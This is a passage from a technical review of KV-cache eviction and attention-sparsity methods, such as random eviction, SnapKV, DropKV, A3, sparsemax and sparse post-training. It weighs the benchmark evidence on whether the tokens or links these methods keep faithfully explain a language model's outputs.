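These results concern image tokens. Neighbouring parts of an image often contain much the same information, so random pruning might work less well on text. The earlier comparisons with random pruning on text, in PoWER-BERT and on competition problems, were small, but a much larger one appeared in September 2026.

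In *Random Attention*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) kept the whole prompt in the cache and evicted tokens from the reasoning trace at random, separately in each attention head. They tested four reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming. The cache could usually hold about a quarter of a typical trace. In the main results, which cover three of the models, random eviction was significantly better than a rival method in 31 of 60 comparisons and significantly worse in one.

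They then tested how much of this depended on protecting the prompt from pruning. The table gives Qwen3-4B's accuracy, in percent, on competition mathematics (MATH500) and difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond). SnapKV ranks tokens by the attention they receive from the most recent positions, and R-KV combines that score with a penalty for tokens whose keys are similar to many other tokens' keys.

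| Tokens kept | Mathematics, prompt unprotected | Mathematics, prompt protected | Science, prompt unprotected | Science, prompt protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | 70.3 | 82.9 | 36.9 | 49.2 |
| R-KV | 81.0 | 81.2 | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Most recent tokens | 24.6 | 84.3 | 9.3 | 51.9 |
| Random | 45.9 | 87.4 | 23.1 | 53.0 |
| *Full cache* | *93.9* | *93.9* | *56.2* | *56.2* |

When the prompt could be evicted, SnapKV beat random eviction by 24 points on mathematics, and R-KV beat it by 35. Both did worse than random eviction once the prompt was protected. So the attention-based scores helped mainly by keeping the question, which a simple rule can do just as well. Wang, Qiu and colleagues argue that earlier papers also found large advantages over random eviction because their random baselines had lost the prompt.

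A score can beat chance by a wide margin just by separating the question from everything else, but a display that highlights the question shows almost nothing about which reasoning steps led to the answer.

Random eviction works here partly because reasoning models repeat results that later steps use, and partly because each head stores its own copy of every token. If eight heads each keep a random quarter of the tokens, the chance that all eight drop a particular token is 0.75⁸, or about 10%. When Wang, Qiu and colleagues planted facts in the cache, the model almost always retrieved facts that survived in several heads but almost never those that survived in only one.

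Random eviction preserved accuracy on the benchmark as well as the best attention-based scores did, even though a random selection contains no information about why the model gave its answer. Preserved accuracy is therefore not enough to show that the surviving tokens explain the answer.

Repetition in a trace can make up for the loss of an influential sentence, so the results don't show that all tokens matter equally. Random eviction also lowered accuracy on mathematics by 6.5 points compared with the full cache. The main comparisons didn't include H2O, so they don't directly test attention summed over all later positions.

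Random eviction did significantly worse only on programming problems with Qwen3-32B, where it scored 80.6% and TriAttention, which predicts future attention, scored 83.4%. Programming prompts are long, and protecting the whole prompt leaves less room for the reasoning trace. A good importance score should also help with facts that appear only once. Such facts are rare in reasoning traces but common in long documents, which most other eviction benchmarks use.

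### Scores that add value vectors or use gradients

The deletion formula suggests that accounting for value vectors should improve an attention score. Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024) tested this in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* with VATP, a method that multiplies a token's attention score by the size of its value vector (the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries). They applied it to two attention scores, H2O's full sum and a sum over recent positions, on two 7-billion-parameter models that kept half of their cache. VATP beat attention alone on 12 to 14 of the 16 LongBench tasks.

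The average gains were smaller than one would expect from those counts. On LLaMA2, the mean over the 16 tasks was 31.8 for H2O alone, 32.2 for H2O with VATP, and 32.7 with the full cache. On Vicuna, VATP raised H2O's mean from 30.5 to 31.5. With half the cache available, there was little lost performance to recover. Guo and colleagues also had to keep the first few tokens by rule, because VATP gives attention sinks low scores.

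*KVCompose* (Akulov, Sana and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion, that attention alone was a simple and reliable criterion for its method. Including the sizes of value vectors brought modest gains for Qwen models in some settings and clearly hurt Llama-3.1-8B, even though those sizes varied by a factor of nearly 100. The comparison used a tenth of RULER, a benchmark of mostly artificial tasks such as finding a hidden item in a long text.

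For each head, KVCompose scores a token by the strongest attention it receives from any position, not by the total or average, so a token that receives strong attention from one position can outrank one that receives a little attention throughout. In KVCompose's tests, the maximum consistently worked better than the average, so the result doesn't support using a plain sum of attention.

Dehghanighobadi and Fischer's later results fit the view that value vectors make little difference in practice. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B scored 47% with summed attention alone and 46% with the size of the value vectors included. Gemma-7B scored 12% and 13%. On Qasper, which asks questions about scientific papers, including the size of the value vectors raised Llama's score from 54% to 58% but did not raise Gemma's 6%.

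Letting some layers keep more tokens than others had a much larger effect. It raised Llama's score on HotpotQA from 47% to 67% without changing the total cache size. The gain did not come from a better measure of which tokens mattered. Benchmarks can therefore isolate the effect of a token score only when the rest of the eviction method stays the same.

The weak results for value vectors don't contradict the mathematics, since attention multiplied by vector size isn't the same as the effect of deleting a token. Benchmarks are also coarse, because a more accurate importance score affects the results only if it changes which tokens are kept and that changes a graded answer.

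Yan and colleagues replaced attention with integrated gradients in AD-TP, a pruning method for text classification and similar tasks. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, AD-TP reduced computation by a factor of 7.8 on average and improved performance by 0.6%.

The score behind that result is a rough version of integrated gradients. By default, Yan and colleagues use one gradient step instead of averaging over many, because extra steps improved performance by less than 1%. They train a small network to predict these scores, so the model doesn't have to compute gradients each time it prunes. The network's rankings had a correlation above 0.75 with the gradient-based ones.

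AD-TP also uses a teacher model to train the pruned one, and it adapts the number of tokens it keeps to each text. Removing the teacher, or the part of the training that teaches token selection, lowered performance by 7% to 8%. The GLUE result therefore shows that the whole system works well, but not how much integrated gradients contributed or whether the remaining tokens explain the predictions of a model given the full text.

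### Eviction methods in late 2026

The newest methods use scores that come closer to calculating each token's influence. DropKV, from October 2026, applies the deletion formula at each of the last eight positions of the prompt and adds up the squared effects. Zhang, Gurses and colleagues tested it on RULER with texts of 128,000 tokens and a cache that held 5% of them.

| Model | Full cache | SnapKV | Best rival | DropKV |
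|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.0 | 76.7 | 79.9 | 83.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 89.0 | 77.7 | 81.4 | 85.4 |

SnapKV and DropKV both use attention from the end of the prompt, so comparing them is a fairly good test of the deletion formula. DropKV's advantage came almost entirely from two of the eleven tasks, both with items hidden in long texts. On one of them, Mistral's score rose from 47.8 to 92.2. The two methods were close on most of the other tasks. On LongBench, which has more varied tasks, DropKV's average beat the best rival's by less than one point on each model.

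These hidden-item tasks are better evidence about a score than most benchmarks, because the researchers know which tokens contain the answer. A large gain means DropKV kept those tokens more often. But keeping 5% of a 128,000-token context leaves 6,400 tokens, so the test doesn't show whether the answer ranked near the top.

Kim and Park (November 2026) tried to capture indirect influence. They treated tokens as points in a network, linked by attention weights, and applied PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. A token scores highly if other high-scoring tokens attend to it. Like attention rollout, this gives credit to tokens whose information may travel through several others. They then multiplied each token's score by the size of its value vector.

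On RULER with half the cache evicted, the better of the two variants was never more than about 0.6 points ahead of Expected Attention. The benchmark offered little evidence that indirect influence matters, though it may matter more than this result suggests.

Kim and Park also ran a test on essays that is closer to a test of influence. They evicted tokens from one layer's cache in Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Evicting tokens based on PageRank changed the probabilities less than evicting at random, keeping recent tokens, or ranking tokens by word frequency or by attention from a single position. Comparing probabilities with those of the full model can reveal changes that don't affect accuracy, but it still tests only whether the retained tokens are enough to reproduce the output.

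### Why a better pruning score need not explain better

Pruning scores are used to keep the tokens a model may need later, while an explanation concerns text the model has already written. In *Learning to Evict from Key-Value Cache*, Moschella, Manduchi and Sener (2026) train a small network for each attention head to rank tokens by how much attention they will receive later. The network's only inputs are each token's key, value and position, so it ranks tokens without the queries that will attend to them.

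Let $F_{(r)}$ be the total future attention received by the token at rank *r*. Training tries to minimise

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{r=1}^{n} r\,F_{(r)}$$

For three tokens with future attention of 5, 3 and 1, multiplying each token's rank by its future attention and adding the results gives 1 × 5 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 14 for the best order and 22 for the reverse. A network that learned to minimize this sum perfectly would rank tokens by their total future attention. It could be an excellent eviction method and still rank an attention sink highly, because the formula doesn't include a token's effect on the answer.

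Moschella and colleagues also point out that a single ranking can serve every cache size only if the best set of ten tokens contains the best set of nine, which contains the best set of eight, and so on. This holds for their cost function because it adds up separate contributions, but not in general. In the earlier example with values of 0, 1 and 10, the best pair to keep is A and C, while the best single token is B. No ranking can produce both choices, so even perfect pruning can't always supply the ordered list of reasons that a heat map seems to show.

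Pruning and explanation should also treat duplicates differently. If five tokens contain the same evidence, a pruning method should keep one and use the space for something else, but an explanation that omits the other four misrepresents where the model could have got its information. Wen, Gao and colleagues varied how much their score depended on attention versus a token's difference from the last token. Pruning by attention alone reached 71.8 on POPE. Pruning by difference alone did much better, reaching 82.8, although difference doesn't measure how the model used a token.

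Other useful features of eviction methods make their output harder to interpret. SnapKV and DropKV spread high scores to neighbouring tokens so that they keep some of the text around a relevant number. DropKV gives each token the highest score within a window of 11 tokens. A heat map of these scores would mark a whole phrase when only one word had a large deletion effect. KVCompose selects tokens separately for each attention head, then stores the selections side by side as "composite tokens". A composite token may combine the key and value of "Paris" in one head with those of "1998" in another, so it doesn't correspond to any single word in the text.

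A faithful explanation can likewise be a poor guide to which tokens to prune. When a model summarizing a lease writes the tenant's name, the tokens that influenced the name may all be in the lease's first line. A method that kept only those tokens would explain the name correctly, but the model could not then state the rent.

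## Removing whole tokens compared with removing single attention links

A model can also save computation by keeping every token but skipping single attention links, each of which is one position's attention to another in one head. Wang and colleagues wrote that SpAtten's removal of whole tokens brings "better interpretability" than the link-level savings of two rival chips, A3 and MNNFast. In their comparison of the three designs, SpAtten gets a tick for "interpretable pruning" and each rival gets a cross.

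They support this only with examples, all from SpAtten, so a reader can't see what A3 or MNNFast would have kept on the same sentences. One example shows each word's running score in every layer of a GPT-2 model, where words such as "published" score highly throughout. Wang and colleagues pointed out this consistency, but a running total produces much of it automatically. A word that receives a lot of attention in the first layer keeps that score in every later layer, even if no later head attends to it.

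### What A3 and MNNFast skip

Ham, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *A³*, started from the observation that most attention weights are close to zero. Their chip treats attention as a search for the few keys that match a query, and it repeats the search for every query in every head:

1. It looks for promising keys. A dot product is a sum of smaller products, one for each component of the two vectors. In each round, the chip picks out the largest and the smallest of these products that it hasn't yet used, and adds them to the scores of the keys they came from. After a preset number of rounds, keys with positive scores go on to the next step.
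2. It computes the exact dot products for those keys and drops any that fall too far below the best one. With a threshold of 5%, it drops a key whose attention weight would be less than a twentieth of the largest.
3. It applies the softmax to the remaining keys only.

The search in A3's first step can miss an important key. For example, if the query is (1, 1) and the keys are (3, −2) and (2, 2), the dot products are 1 and 4, so an exact softmax would give the second key about 95% of the attention. In the first round, the largest component product is 3 and the smallest is −2, both from the first key, so a search that stopped there would keep the first key and drop the second. More rounds solve the problem in this case, but a missing link in A3 doesn't prove that the token would have received little attention in the full model.

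*MnnFast* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for memory networks, which answer questions by looking up stored information. According to Wang and colleagues, the system first computes the attention weights and then skips the value vectors whose weights fall below a threshold.

"Removing a link" can mean removing a token before the softmax or skipping its value vector afterwards, and the two can have very different effects. In the earlier example of a head with an output of 1.2, the first token has 0.7 of the attention but a value of zero. Removing it before the softmax raises the output to 4, because the other two tokens take over its weight. Skipping its value vector after the softmax changes nothing. MNNFast would not skip this token, because it skips only small weights, and A3 would drop a token with so much attention only if its search missed the key.

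SpAtten prunes tokens and can also skip value vectors in individual heads. A word it keeps may therefore have contributed nothing in some heads, and the displays don't show which heads.

In principle, a record of links contains more information than a list of tokens. Removing a token amounts to closing all its links from that layer on, so a record of links can show every token removal, as well as which position was attending and in which head. But the smaller version of BERT has 144 heads, so the record for a 20-token text covers 57,600 links. SpAtten's list of words is short enough for a person to read, which makes it more usable but not more faithful.

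Even that advantage depends on the model. To explain attention, Ham and colleagues use a memory network that is asked "Where is John?" and attends most to the statement "John moved to the garden." The network encodes each statement separately, so each link leads to a whole sentence whose representation doesn't yet include information from the others. A list of the links A3 keeps in such a network would be at least as easy to read as SpAtten's displays.

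### What each kind of removal guarantees

If a method drops a token after layer 3, no later layer can read from that position, but other positions may already have absorbed the token's content. Setting an attention weight to zero in one head is even less certain to remove the token's influence, because in BERT-base the token can still pass on its content through the other 143 heads.

| What the method removes | How long the removal lasts | What it guarantees | What it can hide |
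|---|---|---|---|
| A word, before layer 1 | The whole computation | The word has no effect on the output | The same information elsewhere in the prompt or in the model's training |
| A token, after a later layer (SpAtten) | All later layers | No later layer reads from that position | Content the token had already passed on |
| A key and its value, in one head for one query (A3) | One attention step at one position | The position receives nothing from the token through that head | Routes through other heads, layers and positions |
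| A value vector, in one head for one query (MNNFast) | One attention step at one position | The token adds no content through that head | The same routes, and the token's effect on the other weights |

Removing a token guarantees that its word didn't affect the answer only if the token is removed before layer 1. Removing links can give the same guarantee if it breaks every chain of links from the token to the position where the model produces the answer. If all the removed links have weights of exactly zero, a simple program can find the words in the original text that have no unbroken chain, and so give a guarantee that SpAtten's late pruning can't. However, this requires many zeros in the right places, and the ordinary softmax never produces a zero.

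### Attention with exact zeros

Sparsemax, a replacement for the softmax, does produce zeros. It subtracts the same threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

$$a_i = \max(z_i - \tau,\, 0)$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token *i*, and τ is the value that makes the weights add up to 1. For scores of 1, 0.6 and 0, softmax gives 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18, while sparsemax gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. A variant called sparsegen adds a setting λ, which must be below 1. In its simplest form, it divides the scores by 1 − λ before applying sparsemax, so a larger λ produces sparser attention. With λ = 0.5, these weights become 0.9, 0.1 and 0.

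A heat map with two highlighted words looks more like an explanation than one with faint colour everywhere. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether sparse attention is a better explanation in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*. They trained LSTMs and small two-layer transformers on film reviews (IMDb), single sentences from film reviews (SST) and the hockey and baseball posts that Jain and Wallace had used. They compared attention with gradient-based importance, both for the input words and for the hidden states that the attention weights apply to. The table shows the average agreement (Kendall's tau).

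| Model and task | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Hidden states, softmax | Hidden states, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, hockey and baseball | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, hockey and baseball | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

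In the LSTMs, sparsemax made attention an almost perfect guide to which hidden states mattered. This is partly automatic, since a hidden state with zero weight in the only attention layer can't affect the output. Attention did not become a better guide to which words mattered, because each hidden state also holds information from other words.

Meister and colleagues go further and suggest that sparsity makes attention a worse guide to which words matter. They base this on IMDb, where the agreement between attention and word importance fell as they increased λ. The other datasets don't show a clear decline. Sparsemax lowered the agreement with gradients in four of the six comparisons in the table and raised it in two. When they measured importance by deleting words, the agreement fell in three comparisons and rose in three. Of these twelve differences, only the drop from 0.67 to 0.44 is clearly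 larger than the standard deviations of the results.

Another of their arguments conflicts with their own numbers. They used entropy to measure how widely importance was spread over the words of a text. Entropy is high when many words matter and low when few do. They write that it increased with sparsity. But they define λ so that a larger value means more sparsity, and the correlations they report between λ and entropy are all negative, from −0.41 to −0.94. As printed, these correlations mean that importance became more concentrated as attention became sparser. Either the text or the sign in the table must be wrong, so the result can't support either side.

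They also suspect that sparse attention encourages models to mix more information between positions. But their measure of mixing was slightly lower with sparsemax in five of six comparisons, which is weak evidence against this. They found no good evidence that sparse attention identifies a small set of influential words, and this more cautious conclusion holds up.

### Studies in which sparsity helped

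*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) had reached a more favourable conclusion with a different test, which treats an explanation as a message. A recurrent network classifies a text, an explanation method selects a few of the text's words, and a simple linear model predicts the network's classification from those words alone. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the linear model's prediction matched the network's when each method selected the same number of words (between 4 and 10, depending on the task).

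| How the words were chosen | SST | IMDb | News topics | Yelp reviews | Whether one sentence follows from another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 69.4 | 67.3 | 92.4 | 58.3 | 75.8 |
| Largest gradients | 79.4 | 86.3 | 96.5 | 70.5 | 76.7 |
| Most attention, softmax | 84.2 | 93.1 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 78.7 |
| Most attention, sparsemax | 85.2 | 93.3 | 95.9 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

Sparsemax did better than softmax on four tasks and worse on news topics. However, the two results come from different classifiers, because changing the attention function meant training a new network. Treviso and Martins warn that success rates are comparable only between methods that explain the same classifier. The sparsemax network's predictions may have been easier to guess.

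The advantage disappeared when people replaced the linear model. Given the five most attended words of a film review, people recovered the prediction in 89.3% of cases with softmax and 89.0% with sparsemax. Given four words on the sentence-pair task, they recovered it in 72.0% of cases with softmax and 68.3% with sparsemax.

The test also measures plausibility more than faithfulness, as Treviso and Martins acknowledge when they define success as a criterion of an explanation's plausibility. They argue separately that sparse attention is more faithful "by construction", because words with zero weight can't contribute. But in a recurrent network, zero weight excludes only a word's hidden state, and the word may still contribute through its influence on the hidden state next to it.

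Another of their experiments shows how a method can do well on this test without explaining anything. They trained a word selector together with a linear model that makes predictions from the selector's messages. The two could develop a code, such as sending "the" for positive reviews and "a" for negative ones, so they banned common function words and usually hid the classifier's prediction from the selector. On film reviews, people understood the messages very well (96.8%). On sentence pairs, the linear model recovered 93.5% of the predictions but people recovered only 58.0%, so the selected words were informative mainly to the model trained on them. The same risk applies to any method that processes a whole text before choosing what to keep, because the choice can carry information about the words left out.

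In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) built inputs with a known relevant part, so they did not have to determine what readers find informative. Each input was a mosaic of nine small photographs. One showed a car, plane or bird, which determined the correct label, and the other eight showed something else. One network gave each photograph an attention weight, and another classified the weighted average of all nine. The researchers counted how often the relevant photograph received the most attention.

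With softmax, the classifier attended most to a relevant photograph in 79.8% of mosaics, but it classified 95.0% correctly. In at least 15% of mosaics, it therefore gave the right answer while attending most to an irrelevant photograph. With sparsemax, it attended most to a relevant photograph in 91.4% of mosaics, and its accuracy was similar (95.8%).

The improvement did not appear in the other conditions. When the model averaged features computed from each photograph instead of the photographs themselves, sparsemax found the relevant photograph in 85.5% of cases and softmax in 86.2%. The two also performed about equally on artificial two-dimensional data. These conditions favour sparse attention because the networks process each part separately before averaging. A weight of zero therefore keeps a part's content out of the average, which is no longer true in transformers after the first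 layer.

Pandey and colleagues also show that a model can be accurate while attending to the wrong part of the input. In an artificial task with three classes, the model learned to attend to the relevant part for two classes but to the background for the third. It still classified every example correctly, because an average that looked like background indicated the third class. The relevant part received the most attention only about 67% of the time. Making the attention weights sparser wouldn't necessarily correct this, since the model could attend to a single background part and still give the right answer.

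### Training a model to close its links

Replacing the softmax in a small classifier makes one layer sparse. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, applied the idea to every attention layer of existing language models. They give each link a gate *g* that is either open (1) or closed (0):

$$\text{output}_t = \sum_i g_{ti}\, a_{ti}\, v_i, \qquad P(g_{ti} = 1) = \sigma(q_t \cdot k_i)$$

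The function σ converts the dot product of query and key into a probability. Further training then minimises the expected number of open gates on the condition that the prediction loss stays below a target. The pressure to close gates increases while the loss is below the target and eases when the loss rises above it.

Removing attention links is meant to produce a model whose procedure a person can follow directly from the attention pattern, as in a toy model that adds two-digit numbers. An ordinary four-layer transformer solved the task with information scattered over all positions. A version trained with a penalty on links attended to the two digits it had to add in the first layer, and in the second layer attended to the carried digit only when there was one.

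On average, only 0.22% of attention links stayed open in GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and 0.44% in OLMo-7B. The loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo-7B. OLMo-7B also largely kept its benchmark performance.

Draye and colleagues then tested whether the sparse models were easier to analyse. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of components that account for a particular behaviour. For each task, they compared a normal prompt with an altered one that leads to a wrong answer. They ranked heads and links by how much the model's preference for the right answer changed when they replaced each one's activity with its activity on the altered prompt. They then kept only the highest-ranked components active and counted how many it took to retain 90% of that preference.

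To copy a sequence of letters, the sparse version of GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the original needed 61. On four other tasks, such as completing a sentence with the right person's name, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. These results are much stronger evidence than SpAtten's displays, because the researchers changed the components and measured the effect on the output.

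Some of the reduction in links is automatic, because a closed link can't be part of a circuit. Sparse GPT-2 has about 450 times fewer open links than the original, and sparse OLMo about 230 times fewer, but no circuit shrank by more than a factor of 97, so the circuits take up a larger share of the open links than before. The reduction in heads is smaller, but less of it comes from the way the models were built.

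The researchers also used the sparse models to see how two words work together. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", they traced how the model's internal features for "large" led it to predict "small". Five heads carried 80% of the effect in the sparse GPT-2, compared with more than forty in the original. The keys in these heads responded to both "opposite" and "large". SpAtten might well keep the same two words, but its list of surviving tokens wouldn't show that the model combined them, or where. Link-level analysis therefore comes closer to supporting the reasoning claim than any such list.

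It is less clear that the gates rule out many words. A GPT-2 head has 2,080 possible links in a text of 64 tokens, so keeping 0.22% of them leaves about five. But the model's 144 heads together have about 660 open links, or roughly ten per token. That could be enough to connect most of the text to the final position through chains of links.

Closing a gate also doesn't remove all of a token's influence. The gate acts after the softmax, so the token still lowers the attention weights of the other tokens. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the gate on the first is closed. The other two stay at 0.24 and 0.09, whereas they would have 0.73 and 0.27 if the first token were removed. The head's output is therefore about two thirds smaller than it would be without the token, which is similar to the effect of an attention sink.

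The researchers trained GPT-2 on sequences of 64 tokens and OLMo on sequences of 512, while people now give language models prompts of many thousands of tokens. The circuit tasks were also simple. Longer reasoning may need more open links, or circuits too large for people to interpret.

A more basic limitation is that the circuits explain the retrained model. The training included a term that kept the new model's predictions close to the original's, but two models can make similar predictions through different mechanisms. The original GPT-2 needed 61 heads to copy letters, and a nine-head circuit in the retrained model doesn't show what those 61 were doing. The same objection applies to SpAtten, which also retrains its models. It no longer applies if a developer deploys the sparse model, because the explanation is then about the model people use.

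Draye and colleagues caution that sparse circuits "should not be treated as complete explanations of model behaviour". Attention-sparse training has nevertheless become a recognised line of research. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists it as a separate category, next to methods that make a model's weights or features sparse.

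### Sparse attention in deployed models

Some widely used language models already select links, for speed. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the system that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses. A small component called the lightning indexer scores every earlier token *s* for the current position *t*:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j}\, \text{ReLU}(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s)$$

The sum runs over the indexer's own heads, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The main attention then uses only the highest-scoring tokens, 2,048 per position according to *IndexCache* (2026). A token that is not selected is unavailable to that position in that layer, but the next layer and the next position have their own selections.

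The indexer's queries and keys are separate from those of the main attention, according to *AttentionIndex* (2026). *IndexCache* explains that in the first stage of training, the indexer learns to reproduce each layer's full attention, combined over heads. Its scores therefore predict something close to a summed attention score for one position and, like that score, don't take value vectors into account.

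The indexer also selects too many tokens for its selection to serve as an explanation. If the prompt has fewer than 2,048 tokens, it selects all of them. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, it selects only 2%, but that is still several pages of text.

The indexer's selections are harder to interpret in DeepSeek's later models. *SPIN* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-V4 compresses the context by a factor of four before the indexer scores it, so a selected entry no longer corresponds to a single token. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), only 21 of the 41 layers with long-range attention in V4-Flash use the indexer. The other 20 attend to a version of the context compressed by a factor of 128, so a token can affect the answer through those layers even if no indexer selects it.

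Researchers have looked at what similar indexers select. *LISA* (2026) shows the top 256 tokens for two examples, which it describes as illustrative. Most were close to the current position, and the more distant ones included punctuation and attention sinks. In *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), a model had to find a fact hidden in a long prompt. In one layer, attention from the final question fell mainly on the task description, the question itself and, above all, the hidden fact. This shows that the selection kept the fact available and the model attended to it, but not how much the answer depended on the selected tokens.

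The usual measures compare the selected tokens with attention, not with the model's output. *AttentionIndex* counts how many of the indexer's original top choices a faster method recovers, and *LongCat Sparse Attention* measures how much of the full attention the selected tokens would have received. No one appears to have published a test of whether the tokens DeepSeek's indexer selects explain what the model writes.

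Such a test would need prompts much longer than 2,048 tokens. Researchers would record which tokens the indexer selects as the model begins its answer, then delete some of them from the prompt and measure how much the answer's probability changes. For comparison, they would delete unselected tokens of the same kind from nearby positions. They could also leave a token in the prompt but prevent the indexer from selecting it while the model writes the answer. If deleting the token changes the answer but blocking its selection doesn't, its information must have reached the answer by another route.

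### How to compare the two approaches directly

None of these studies tests whether token pruning or link removal gives the better explanation of the same model. A fair comparison could start from one language model and retrain two copies to the same loss, one with SpAtten's token pruning and one with the gates of Draye and colleagues. Both copies would then answer questions about documents with planted facts, some stated once and some twice, so that the researchers know where the relevant information is.

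For each answer, the researchers would use each method to choose ten words from the prompt. With the pruned copy, they would take the ten words with the highest running scores. With the gated copy, a program would trace the open links back from the answer, multiply the weights along each route as attention rollout does, and choose the ten words with the strongest routes. The researchers would then delete each set of words from the prompt and compare the effect with that of deleting ten random words.

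Researchers should run this test on both the retrained copies and the original model. If the words a method selects matter to the copy retrained with that method but not to the original, the method explains only that copy. The planted duplicates would show whether either method identifies both places where a fact appears.

A second test would check claims about how words interact. SpAtten's sentence-similarity display, which kept "upset" and "bothering", suggests that BERT compared the two. In the gated copy, researchers could keep both words in the text but close every chain of links that connects them before their information meets at the position that produces the score. If BERT compares the words through those links, closing them should change the similarity score more than closing the links between two unrelated words does. If the score stays the same, each word may still have mattered,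 but BERT did not compare them through those links.
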